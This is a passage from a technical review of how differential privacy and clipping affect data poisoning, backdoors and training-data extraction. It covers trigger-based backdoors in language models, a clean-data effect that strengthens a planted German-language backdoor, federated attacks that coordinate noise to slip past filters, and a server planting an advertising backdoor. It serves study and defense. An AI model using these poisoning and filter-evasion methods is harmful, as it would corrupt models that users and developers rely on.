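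Clipping and noise could also work better together than alone. When BERT classified movie reviews, the attack succeeded 50.1% of the time with clipping alone, 90.8% with noise alone and 33.9% with both, while accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 87.5%. There may therefore be no general answer to the dispute over whether clipping or noise provides the protection. Xu and colleagues report no ε for any of these models, but ε would be enormous at a noise multiplier of 0.005, so these results are evidence about DP-SGD's clipping and noise at settings that provide practically no privacy.

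The defense worked poorly on short questions, which averaged 11 words. With only 25 poisoned questions in the training set, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate on BERT to 16%, but this required a limit so tight that accuracy fell from 95.8% to 62.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger is harder to suppress when it makes up more of the text.

Changing the trigger could also defeat settings that had worked before, so a developer who tunes the clipping limit against one trigger cannot assume that it will stop another. In a second attack, Xu and colleagues used a trained model's gradients to search for three trigger words that would mislead it. On the encyclopedia entries, this raised the attack's success rate against the convolutional network from 0.2% to 98.6% at the same clipping limit of 10⁻⁵. Stopping the attack required a limit of 10⁻⁷, which reduced accuracy by about 1.6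 points. On the movie reviews, however, the new trigger succeeded less often than the old one at the same limit (17.5% against 51.6%).

### Clean data can strengthen poison

In most experiments on poisoning, extra clean data either weakens the attack or has little effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it makes the attack work. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction answered 72% of general questions in German if the prompt contained the name Michael, and always answered in English if it contained another name.

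The effect also occurs without such hidden signals. In another experiment, 600 examples paired the name Michael with bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like a person from the 19th century in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised this to 71.9%. A small handwritten-digit classifier poisoned with a white patch behaved similarly.

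Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger (Michael) and the task (writing number lists) always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and little of it appears in normal conversation. Clean lists show that the task can occur without German, which leaves the trigger as the better predictor. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behavior that appears when the trigger is present is

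$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise L above about 6%. This agrees with their finding that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor, even with 100,000 clean ones.

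These results do not contradict the privacy guarantee, which holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains. But adding clean data lets a developer certify a smaller ε with the same noise, so the certified ε could fall while the backdoor grows stronger. Because clean data can strengthen a backdoor, a developer also cannot judge a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone.

When Clarke and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4b-it with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, the German backdoor never appeared. Comparing private and ordinary training can therefore be misleading if the two use different optimizers.

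### Private pretraining remains untested

DP-SGD during fine-tuning protects only against poison in the fine-tuning data. Google's *VaultGemma* warns that calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private can create "a false sense of security", because its original training data remains unprotected. Likewise, the guarantee in Waheed and colleagues' experiment would not have covered a backdoor already in Llama-3.2-3B.

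As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that poisons the pretraining data of VaultGemma or any other privately trained language model. Repeating the 250-document attack with DP-SGD would be a start, but a failed attack would be hard to interpret on its own. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each, so a single poisoned sequence would have had very little effect on an update even without clipping or noise. The experiment would therefore need an ordinary model trained with the same batch size and optimizer, and another trained with clipping but no noise. It would also need to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, to test whether DP-SGD's protection depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

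## Studies of training shared among many parties

In the experiments described so far, one developer held all the training data. In federated learning, many parties each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the resulting changes, called an update, to a server that averages the updates into a shared model. Google has trained the word predictor in its phone keyboard this way. The server never receives the data, so it cannot filter out poisoned records. A malicious participant can also send an update that no real data would produce.

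In central differential privacy, participants send their exact updates to a trusted server, which clips them and adds noise to the total. In local differential privacy, each participant randomizes their own update before sending it, so nobody has to trust the server. But the local version relies on participants to follow the procedure, and a dishonest one can send anything they like.

### How correcting for noise magnifies a false report

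Suppose 10,000 people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question, and the true answer is yes for 3,000 of them. With randomized response, each person reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1, people report the truth 52.5% of the time. The analyst can expect about 4,900 yes reports, 1,575 from people whose true answer is yes and 3,325 from people whose true answer is no.

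If nobody's true answer were yes, about 4,750 reports would still say yes, and if everybody's were, about 5,250 would, a difference of 500. To estimate the true share, the analyst subtracts 4,750 from the number of yes reports and divides by 500, which gives 30% here. Each extra yes report therefore adds 20 people to the estimated number whose true answer is yes.

Now suppose that 2% of the respondents, 200 people whose true answer is no, skip the randomization and report yes. Honest randomization would have produced about 95 yes reports from them, so the total rises by 105 to 5,005 and the estimate rises from a minority to 51%. If they had lied about their answer but then randomized it properly, the estimate would have risen only to 32%.

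In general, changing one report from no to yes moves the estimate as much as (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) people would. Stronger privacy increases this factor.

| ε | Truthful reports | People that one changed report counts as | Rise in the estimate from 200 dishonest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.1 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.2 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.1 | 5.1 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 21.0 points |

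At ε = 0.1, the survey would have a standard error of about 10 points even if everyone were honest, so the analyst might mistake the manipulation for random error. With a million respondents, the standard error would fall to 1 point, but dishonest people making up 2% of the sample (20,000 people) would still raise the estimate by 21 points. A trusted server that collected the true answers could provide the same ε by adding noise of about 10 people to the count, or 0.1 points in the original survey. The 200 dishonest people could then move the result by only 2 points.

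### Why a better local method cannot avoid the problem

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness affects every local method in which each participant sends one message without further exchanges, not only randomized response. For a yes-or-no question, any such method with δ = 0 is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing. An attacker can therefore choose a false randomized answer, process it as the method requires and send the result.

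They then compared two populations. In one, the true answers are evenly split and m of the n participants always report yes. In the other, everyone is honest but more people's true answer is yes. No analyst can reliably tell the two apart from the reports, even when the true shares differ by an amount proportional to (1/ε)(m/n + 1/√n). Robust statistics cannot fix this, because the reports lack the information needed to separate the two cases. Local privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the sender's data, so a small change in the messages looks like a large change in the data.

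The damage can be much greater when there are many possible answers. When the goal is to estimate how often people type each of d words, an attack by Cheu and colleagues distorts the result about √d/ε times as much as lying about one's data would. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, that is a factor of 100, so about 1% of participants could make the estimate useless (ignoring constants and logarithms). The simplest extension of randomized response, in which each participant sends one bit per word, is roughly another 100 times worse. The most resistant methods collect a single bit from each participant.

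For averages of gradients, which matter more for training, the best methods limit the magnification to about 1/ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors, however many parameters the model has. This is much better than the result for word frequencies, but stronger local privacy still gives a dishonest participant more influence.

### Central and local noise against backdoors

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested local and central noise against backdoors. In their local version, unlike the one in the survey above, each participant trains with DP-SGD, so the guarantee covers single records in that participant's data. In their central version, the server provides a guarantee that covers everything a participant contributes.

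In the main experiment, 2,400 participants with 100 images each trained a classifier of handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection. The server used 24 participants in each of 300 rounds, and one of the 24 was always an attacker. The attacker turned one corner pixel white in images, labeled those images as zeros and scaled up the resulting update so that it would dominate the average.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
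|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping each update at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 plus a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone, but this conclusion depends on comparing it with a clipping limit of 5. With a limit of 3, clipping stopped the backdoor almost as well as central privacy at ε = 3 and left the model about 12 percentage points more accurate. The argument for adding noise is that it protects privacy. In a separate test with four participants, clipping reduced the accuracy of a malicious participant's membership inference only from 75% to 74%, while central privacy at ε = 5.8 reduced it to 52%,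 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The guarantee does not explain the low success rate at ε = 3 either. The privacy calculation assumes that participants are chosen at random, so each would take part in about three of the 300 rounds. It does not cover a single attacker who took part in every round. If a different attacker appeared each time, there were 300 attackers, and ε = 3 bounds the influence of only one participant.

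The defense was weaker for a language task. The attacker wanted a word predictor trained on Reddit comments to complete three sentences about London in a chosen way, such as "people in London are aggressive". Central privacy at ε = 1.2 cut the attack's success rates from 78–83% to 39–50%. The predictor's accuracy, already low, fell from 19% to 16%.

When attackers skipped the local noise that honest participants added, the backdoor worked better than it had without any defense. Naseri and colleagues suggest that private training restricts the updates honest participants can produce, while attackers who ignore it have more freedom. Attackers can't skip central noise, because the server clips the updates and adds the noise after receiving them.

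### Certificates against malicious participants

When the server protects whole participants, the group privacy lemma applies to k participants, however many records each one poisons. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2022) used this to derive two types of certificate that hold whether the malicious participants plant triggers, switch labels or scale up their updates. Certified prediction guarantees that the label for a given input stays the same. Certified attack inefficacy limits how far attackers can reduce their expected cost, much as the theorem of Ma and colleagues does for records.

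The lemma shows how many malicious participants a certified prediction can withstand. Suppose that, averaged over the randomness of training, a model assigns 99% of its confidence to the label "cat" for some image. Then k malicious participants can multiply the remaining 1% by at most e^(kε), plus a small term for δ. "Cat" stays ahead as long as the result is below 50%. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee covers 39 malicious participants at ε = 0.1, 7 at ε = 0.5, 3 at ε = 1, 1 at ε = 3 and none at ε = 4.

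Three participants out of 2,400 are only 0.1%, and someone who can register fake accounts may control far more. A certificate against one or two participants would be more useful to a group of four hospitals that know each other. But noise that hides one participant among four lowers accuracy much more than noise that hides one among thousands. In the four-participant test by Naseri and colleagues, central privacy at ε = 5.8 lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 82% to 69%. At that ε, certifying a prediction against a single malicious participant would require the model's confidence in its answer to exceed 99.8%.

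As with certificates for a single developer, the guarantee does not extend to the answers of any one trained model.

### Malicious updates that hide in the noise

Many federated systems also use filters that discard suspicious updates. These filters can detect malicious updates because they often resemble one another and differ from honest ones, but local noise can hide this pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that attackers can exploit this to get past the filters without weakening their backdoor much.

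The researchers first tried two simple attacks. In one, attackers added the required noise, which made them hard to distinguish from honest participants but also weakened the backdoor. In the other, they added no noise and the backdoor was strong, but several filters caught them. The new attack combines the advantages of both. Malicious participants disguise their updates so that each looks noisy by itself, and they coordinate the disguises to cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

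The tests used three image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a collection of tweets labeled by sentiment. Thirty of 120 participants trained in each round, and six of the thirty were malicious. On average across the four datasets and six filters, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time, the attack with the required noise 57.5%, and the attack without noise 51.9%. The results on MNIST differed between filters.

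| Filter | Required noise, ε = 5 | No noise, ε = 5 | Coordinated, ε = 5 | Coordinated, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Flame | 69% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 5, the Flame filter kept 2% of the malicious updates that had no noise, but 92% of the coordinated ones. It kept only 44% of the honest updates, so it was helping the attackers. Weakening privacy to ε = 10 meant that honest participants added less noise, and three of the six filters then stopped the backdoor attack.

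The average of 90.3% overstates the danger in some respects, partly because the attackers made up a fifth of the participants. When the server chose participants at random and only 5% of them were malicious, the attack's success rate on MNIST ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the filter. The CIFAR-10 models were also only about 20% to 36% accurate in these random-selection tests, even at ε = 20, and few developers would release such a classifier. On MNIST, however, the attacked models were usually about 90% accurate at ε = 5, so the attack does not require an inaccurate model.

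Noise added by the server does not cancel out in this way, but it reduced accuracy when the participants had already added their own. In one MNIST test, enough server noise to cut the attack's success from 99.9% to 42.5% also cut accuracy from 88% to 11%, about the level of guessing among ten digits. Li and colleagues note that if only the server adds noise, the attackers have no participant noise to imitate, but they did not test that arrangement.

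Local noise also makes clipping by the server less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of a million parameters has a length of about 10, even if the honest update has a length of only 1. A server that clips at 1 would therefore shrink the useful part of every honest update about tenfold. Raising the limit to 10 would avoid most of this shrinkage, but it would also let through a malicious update ten times as long as the honest update before noise.

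### A dishonest server

Central privacy assumes that the server is honest. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a server that plants a backdoor in a language model trained by several parties to answer medical, legal or mental health questions. If a user asks for a clinic, for example, the model advertises a particular one. The server uses the participants' updates to estimate what their data looks like, writes similar examples that contain the advertisement, and trains the finished model on them just before release.

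To defend against the backdoor, participants clipped their updates and added noise before sending them. The backdoor in LLaMA-3.1-8B still succeeded 100% of the time when participants trained all the parameters and 95% of the time when they trained only a small set of added weights. But the noise multiplier was only 0.0001, the largest value at which training remained stable. Zhu and colleagues do not consider this a practical privacy defense, so the experiment does not show that a meaningful privacy guarantee would fail to stop the backdoor.

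Before any attack, clipping and this small amount of noise reduced the average quality of the model's answers, as rated by another language model, from 7.7 to 3.7 out of 10. Noise can be too weak for privacy and still too strong for learning because the model has so many parameters. In the direction of any one update, the noise was typically a ten-thousandth of the clipping limit, but its total length across all eight billion parameters was about nine times that limit.

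More noise would have made the participants' data harder to reconstruct, but the server did not need an accurate reconstruction to plant the backdoor. When the server used invented medical questions and no information from the updates, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time, although the model's answers became noticeably worse. Good reconstructions mainly helped the server keep the answers' quality high and avoid suspicion.

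Stronger privacy could not rule out this attack in principle, because the server changes the model after the participants have finished. This change counts as post-processing, so the privacy guarantee still holds for the backdoored model. Checks on the finished model are more relevant. The server's last change was two to three times as large as the change in a normal round, which participants could notice, though a careful server might make a smaller one. In another test, 100 more training steps on a participant's own clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 8%.

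### When noise helps the defender

Noise helps against malicious participants when an honest server adds it after clipping every update. The attacker cannot skip or cancel the noise, and the server does not need to recognize which updates are malicious. The experiments on digits suggest, though, that clipping may provide most of the protection. Noise that participants add themselves is more likely to hide an attacker, especially if the server relies on filters or has to magnify weak signals to correct for the noise.

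If neither the participants nor the server can be trusted, a federation needs another way to enforce the clipping and the noise. Cheu and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that let the parties jointly compute what a trusted server would have computed, or checks that each device runs the correct software. Hiding the individual updates from the server is not enough, because the filters then cannot inspect them. The parties also need proof that the server combined the updates correctly. Such proofs exist, but Zhu and colleagues consider them still resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.

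## Proofs and planted-secret tests on data extraction

A secret that appears in only one record gets the full single-record guarantee. The resulting limit on data extraction depends on ε and on how easily someone could guess the secret without the model.

### A limit based on blind guessing

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) define an informed adversary as an attacker who has the trained model and knows every training record except one, z. Few real attackers know this much, but any limit that holds for this attacker also holds for weaker ones.

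Let D₋ be the known records, M the private training method and R the attacker's procedure for turning a model into a guess. If δ = 0, differential privacy requires for every possible z that

$$\Pr[R(M(D_-\cup\{z\}))=z]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(M(D_-))=z].$$

Now average both sides over the possible values of z, weighted by how likely the attacker thought each one beforehand. On the right-hand side, training never used z, so the guess is blind. It is correct with probability at most κ, the chance of the best blind guess. Therefore

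$$\Pr[\text{reconstruction}]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\kappa .$$

For a random six-digit code, κ is one in a million. An attacker with the model can guess the code with probability at most 0.0007% at ε = 2 and at most 0.3% at ε = 8. If the code appears in five records, group privacy replaces ε with 5ε, and the limit at ε = 2 rises to 2.2%.

These ceilings apply to one guess at one chosen person's code. With 100 guesses, the chance of guessing the code without the model is 0.01%, and the ceilings are 100 times as high, about 0.07% at ε = 2 and 30% at ε = 8. If a million records each contain a different person's random code, an attacker who does not care whose code they get can make one blind guess per record and get one right on average. Access to the model can raise that average to about 7 at ε = 2 and about 3,000 at ε = 8.

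A positive δ raises the ceiling for one record to e^ε κ + δ. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes practically no difference here, but fine-tuning experiments often use δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 2, this larger δ raises the ceiling for the six-digit code from 0.0007% to 0.0017% if the code appears in one record, and from 2.2% to 5.65% if it appears in five. Once δ dominates, making the secret longer hardly lowers the ceiling, which is still 0.001% for a random 16-digit number in one record.

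That floor comes from summarizing training in a single pair (ε, δ). Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, instead use the full trade-off curve f and prove that an attacker succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ). For a method that satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.5 (ε ≈ 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵), this bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the 16-digit number and 1.2% for the six-digit code in five records.

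### Why membership is harder to hide than a secret

An ε that is too large to prevent membership inference can still prevent extraction, because the two attackers start with very different odds of guessing correctly. The table gives the upper limits on success for one guess with δ = 0. For membership, the limit is the highest possible accuracy when the record is equally likely to be in or out of the data.

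| What the attacker wants to know | Blind chance | Ceiling at ε = 2 | Ceiling at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the data | 1 in 2 | 88% | 99.97% |
| A random four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 30% |
| A date of birth in the past century | 1 in 36,525 | 0.02% | 8% |
| A random six-digit code | 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.3% |
| A random 16-digit number | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ % | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ % |

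With an ε of 8, the attacker's chance of success can double at most about 11.5 times. One doubling turns a 50% chance into a certainty, but a one-in-a-million chance would have to double about 20 times.

The blind chance depends on what the attacker already knows and wants. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car. Nobody could guess all its pixels, but an attacker may want only the four digits on the license plate, which have 10,000 possible values. An attacker who knows that a code is probably a birthday also has much better odds than one in a million. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safer than it is by assuming too low a blind chance.

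Protecting only against extraction can preserve a lot of accuracy. Hayes and colleagues privately trained the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and got 62% accuracy at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 94% without privacy. At ε = 10, the Gaussian formula limits the chance of extracting a one-in-a-million secret to about 0.3%. If users do not mind others knowing that they took part, as on a social network with public membership, a developer might reasonably choose the ε = 10 model for its higher accuracy.

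### Tighter bounds for DP-SGD

Balle and colleagues also derived a bound from Rényi differential privacy, which measures an average of the privacy loss over possible outcomes instead of its worst case. For T steps of DP-SGD that each use every record, with noise multiplier σ, the bound is

$$\Pr[\text{reconstruction}]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\kappa}-\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2\sigma^2}}\right)^{2}\right),$$

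as long as the first square root is larger than the second. The bound works well for secrets that are hard to guess but poorly for short lists of candidates. Suppose that the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to ten equally likely candidates, and that training has ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The simple formula e^ε κ then gives no limit at all, and the Rényi bound gives about 99%.

Hayes and colleagues derived their bound directly from the noise that DP-SGD adds, without using either summary. In the same example, their bound is about 76%. They also built an attack to test how tight the bound was. Their attacker sees the noisy gradient at every step and subtracts the contributions of all known records. The attacker then computes the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced and picks the candidate whose gradients best match what remains. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded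 almost as often as the bound allowed at ε = 1, 10 and 100, so the bound could not be made much tighter in that setting.

Most attackers see only the finished model. An earlier attack by Balle and colleagues used only the final parameters. It could reconstruct training images from ordinary models but failed on models trained with any reasonable privacy setting. The strong results of Hayes and colleagues therefore show what someone with access to the training process could do.

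They also showed that ε and δ alone do not determine the risk of reconstruction. They fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 steps and ten candidates, then varied the share of records in each batch and adjusted the noise to match. With 1% of the records per batch, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With 99%, the bound was about 35% and the success rate about 32%. The two training runs' trade-off curves agree at the stated ε and δ but differ elsewhere. A developer who cares about extraction should therefore compute the bound from the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps.

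Kulynych and colleagues extended this approach to other privacy risks and other private methods. Their inequality also covers attribute inference, where the attacker tries to learn one unknown fact about a person, and re-identification, where the attacker looks for a description that fits only that person's record. To put these risks on one scale, they subtract the blind chance from the ceiling and find the blind chance that makes the difference largest.

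They applied this to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. This bound falls to 73 points under a Rényi analysis and to 52 under their own. If the curve is close to Gaussian, 52 points corresponds to a μ of about 1.4, and an attacker with a one in 10,000 chance of success without the release would have at most about a 1% chance with it.

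Better accounting also lets a developer add less noise for the same protection. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on movie-review sentences and allowed reconstruction to become at most 15 percentage points more likely. Accuracy was 52% with the noise that the Rényi analysis required and 70% with the smaller amount that their own analysis required. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) offers another way to set the noise from a target for reconstruction. Its algorithm uses sample data to estimate how unpredictable the protected records are.

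### How planted secrets measure leakage

To measure leakage fairly with an attack, a researcher must know the secret, how often it appears in the training data and how hard it is to guess. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues knew all three in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) because they inserted made-up secrets, called canaries, into the training data.

In a typical test, a passage ends in a random number. The researcher trains a model on data that includes the passage, then has the model score every possible ending and ranks the endings by likelihood. The result is the secret's exposure,

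$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible secrets})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true one}).$$

For a six-digit secret, exposure runs from 0 bits to about 20, and each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A secret ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 10 bits. The model would probably never output that secret, but an attacker who can check 1,000 guesses would find it.

Rankings also give a lower limit on ε. If δ is negligible, a random secret that appears in one record can be among the first r of N possibilities with probability at most e^ε r/N. If half of the planted secrets rank in the top 1%, then e^ε must be at least 50, and ε at least 3.9. (A careful audit also allows for sampling error.)

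Auditors can avoid training hundreds of models, as the poisoning-based audits of image classifiers did, by planting many secrets in a single run. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated 6,000 passages, planted a random half and kept the other half for comparison. They then measured how much more likely fine-tuning had made each passage. For a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of planted passages above it, and the false alarm rate is the share of unplanted ones. From these two rates they estimated

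$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(\text{detection rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

A detection rate of 75% with 25% false alarms gives a μ of 1.35, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an ε of about 6.

The choice of passages affected the result. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. They tried random tokens, real emails, templates filled with invented personal details, and text that a language model had generated at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Membership inference worked best on very unusual generated text, while extraction worked best on more natural text, which the model was more likely to produce. Random tokens were usually harder to detect than generated text, perhaps because the model cannot easily learn such unfamiliar text from limited fine-tuning.

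The main experiments did not use private training, but additional tests did. In some of these, the generated passages leaked while every other kind gave a μ below 1.35, which Mitchell and colleagues consider insignificant. Testing only the older kinds would have wrongly suggested that the model hardly leaked. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports a similar effect in private image classifiers, where planted images optimized for detection generally raised the measured ε. They did so less consistently at a promised ε of 1, where the noise hid more of the signal.

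Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether a developer can avoid leaks by releasing only text written by the fine-tuned model. They generated 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second model on them. The second model leaked much less than the first, but it still revealed which passages had been in the original data and completed some of them. If the first model had been trained with differential privacy, the guarantee would also cover the synthetic emails, because generating them is only post-processing.

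### Audits of privately trained language models

Membership inference on language models succeeds mainly against fine-tuning data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that under rigorous conditions, existing attacks on single pretraining records do no better than chance, partly because models usually train on each record only once. Stronger attacks require training hundreds of comparison models or combining evidence from many sentences. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and models often train on each record several times.

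*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original on the words to which the fine-tuned model assigns the lowest probability. On Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on clinical notes without differential privacy, the attack identified 42.5% of the training notes while wrongly flagging 1% of the notes outside the training set. If each note were one record, a guarantee of ε = 3 with a negligible δ would have limited the detection rate to about 20% at the same false-alarm rate.

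Few audits compare the promised ε of a private language model with a measured one. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) did so for GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Enron emails at promised values of 4 and 8. When training adjusted all the parameters, the measured ε was mostly above 1. When it adjusted only a small set of added weights, the audit did not always give a value above 1. Kulynych and colleagues note that attackers with the full access that the proofs assume can nearly reach the proven limit, so the gap between promised and measured values does not mean that the proofs are loose.

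In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested extraction directly by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other fine-tuning examples, repeating each secret from 1 to 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each secret and prompted the model to continue it. The table combines all repetition levels and three training runs, so each percentage of secrets is out of 2,400. The last two columns give accuracy at choosing which of three logical relations holds between two sentences.

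| Model | Secrets extracted, no privacy | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 | Accuracy, clipping only | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.7% | 28.8% | 0% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 5.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Without differential privacy, Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16% of the secrets that appeared five times, but 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With clipping alone, secrets had to appear more often before two of the models revealed them, but Llama-3.2-1B still revealed every secret that appeared 50 times. Clipping raised the share of secrets that Gemma-3-1B revealed at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect the fine-tuning data, and without private fine-tuning it revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared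 50 times.

Noor and colleagues extracted none of the secrets from models trained with DP-SGD, even when they sampled ten answers for each secret. The privacy guarantee cannot explain this for the repeated secrets, because it covers single training examples. For a secret that appears 50 times, ε rises from 5 to 250, which is too large to limit extraction in practice. The 9,600 failed attempts are also limited evidence, because only 240 on each model involved secrets that appeared 50 times. A true extraction rate of about 1% for those secrets would be compatible with the result.

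The private models may also have leaked no secrets because they learned little. VaultGemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The private models gave planted secrets about the same likelihood as secrets absent from their training data, and membership inference did no better than chance. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes with and without privacy. This makes the comparison clean, but those settings may not suit private training. They found no extraction at ε = 3 or ε = 8 either, and they did not compute a measured ε. A stronger audit would use private models that perform well and secrets designed to be easy to detect.

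Membership inference is not a reliable substitute for testing extraction. Membership scores were poor predictors of which planted secrets Noor and colleagues could extract. The best score ranked an extracted secret above an unextracted one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add training data may also make a model leak other people's records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a classifier that labels an image by a majority vote of the three most similar training images. To find out whether a victim's image is in the training data, the attacker adds two copies of it, one labeled correctly and one incorrectly, and a slightly altered third copy with the same wrong label. The attacker then queries the classifier once with the original image. If the victim's correctly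 labeled image is present, the three exact copies vote and the answer is right. If not, the altered copy takes the third vote and the answer is wrong.

Results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but a similar method works. The attacker adds mislabeled copies of the target record, which make the correctly labeled original look like an outlier and increase its effect on the model. On CIFAR-10, eight mislabeled copies raised the detection rate from 7% to 59% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Poisoning helped most against typical images, which had been the safest.

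Tramèr and colleagues also planted six-digit secrets in about three million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker added 64 copies of the passage that preceded the secret to the training data, each followed by zeros. The model became so confident in the zeros that the true number stood out more. When the attacker could also choose the passage before the secret, the median number of guesses needed fell from 9,018 to 230.

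These models had no privacy guarantee, but the earlier formula gives the smallest ε that would allow such a leak. Finding half of the secrets within 9,018 guesses would require an ε of at least 4.0, and finding half within 230 guesses would require at least 7.7. Under a guarantee of ε = 2 with a negligible δ, the chance of finding the secret within 230 guesses would be at most 0.17%, however much poison the attacker added.

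The amount of poison does not matter because the guarantee holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains. The bound compares two datasets that both include the attacker's records and differ only in the victim's record. Poisoning could weaken the victim's protection only by getting the secret into more records, for example by tricking the victim into repeating it.

Poisoning cannot raise leakage above the proven bound, but it can bring leakage closer to it, so audits on clean data may be too optimistic, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. They tested a cap on each example's loss rather than differentially private training. The cap is similar to clipping but gives no privacy guarantee. A moderate cap made poisoning much less effective but left ordinary membership inference fairly successful. A very tight cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance and lowered model accuracy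 from 91% to 87%, but poisoning could still triple the attack's detection rate.

An attacker might also publish a pretrained model whose weights are chosen so that fine-tuning leaves clear traces of individual records. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights that do not depend on the private data, so the limit on leakage from the fine-tuning data is the same even if the weights were tampered with. This assumes that the developer's own software clips the gradients and adds the noise.

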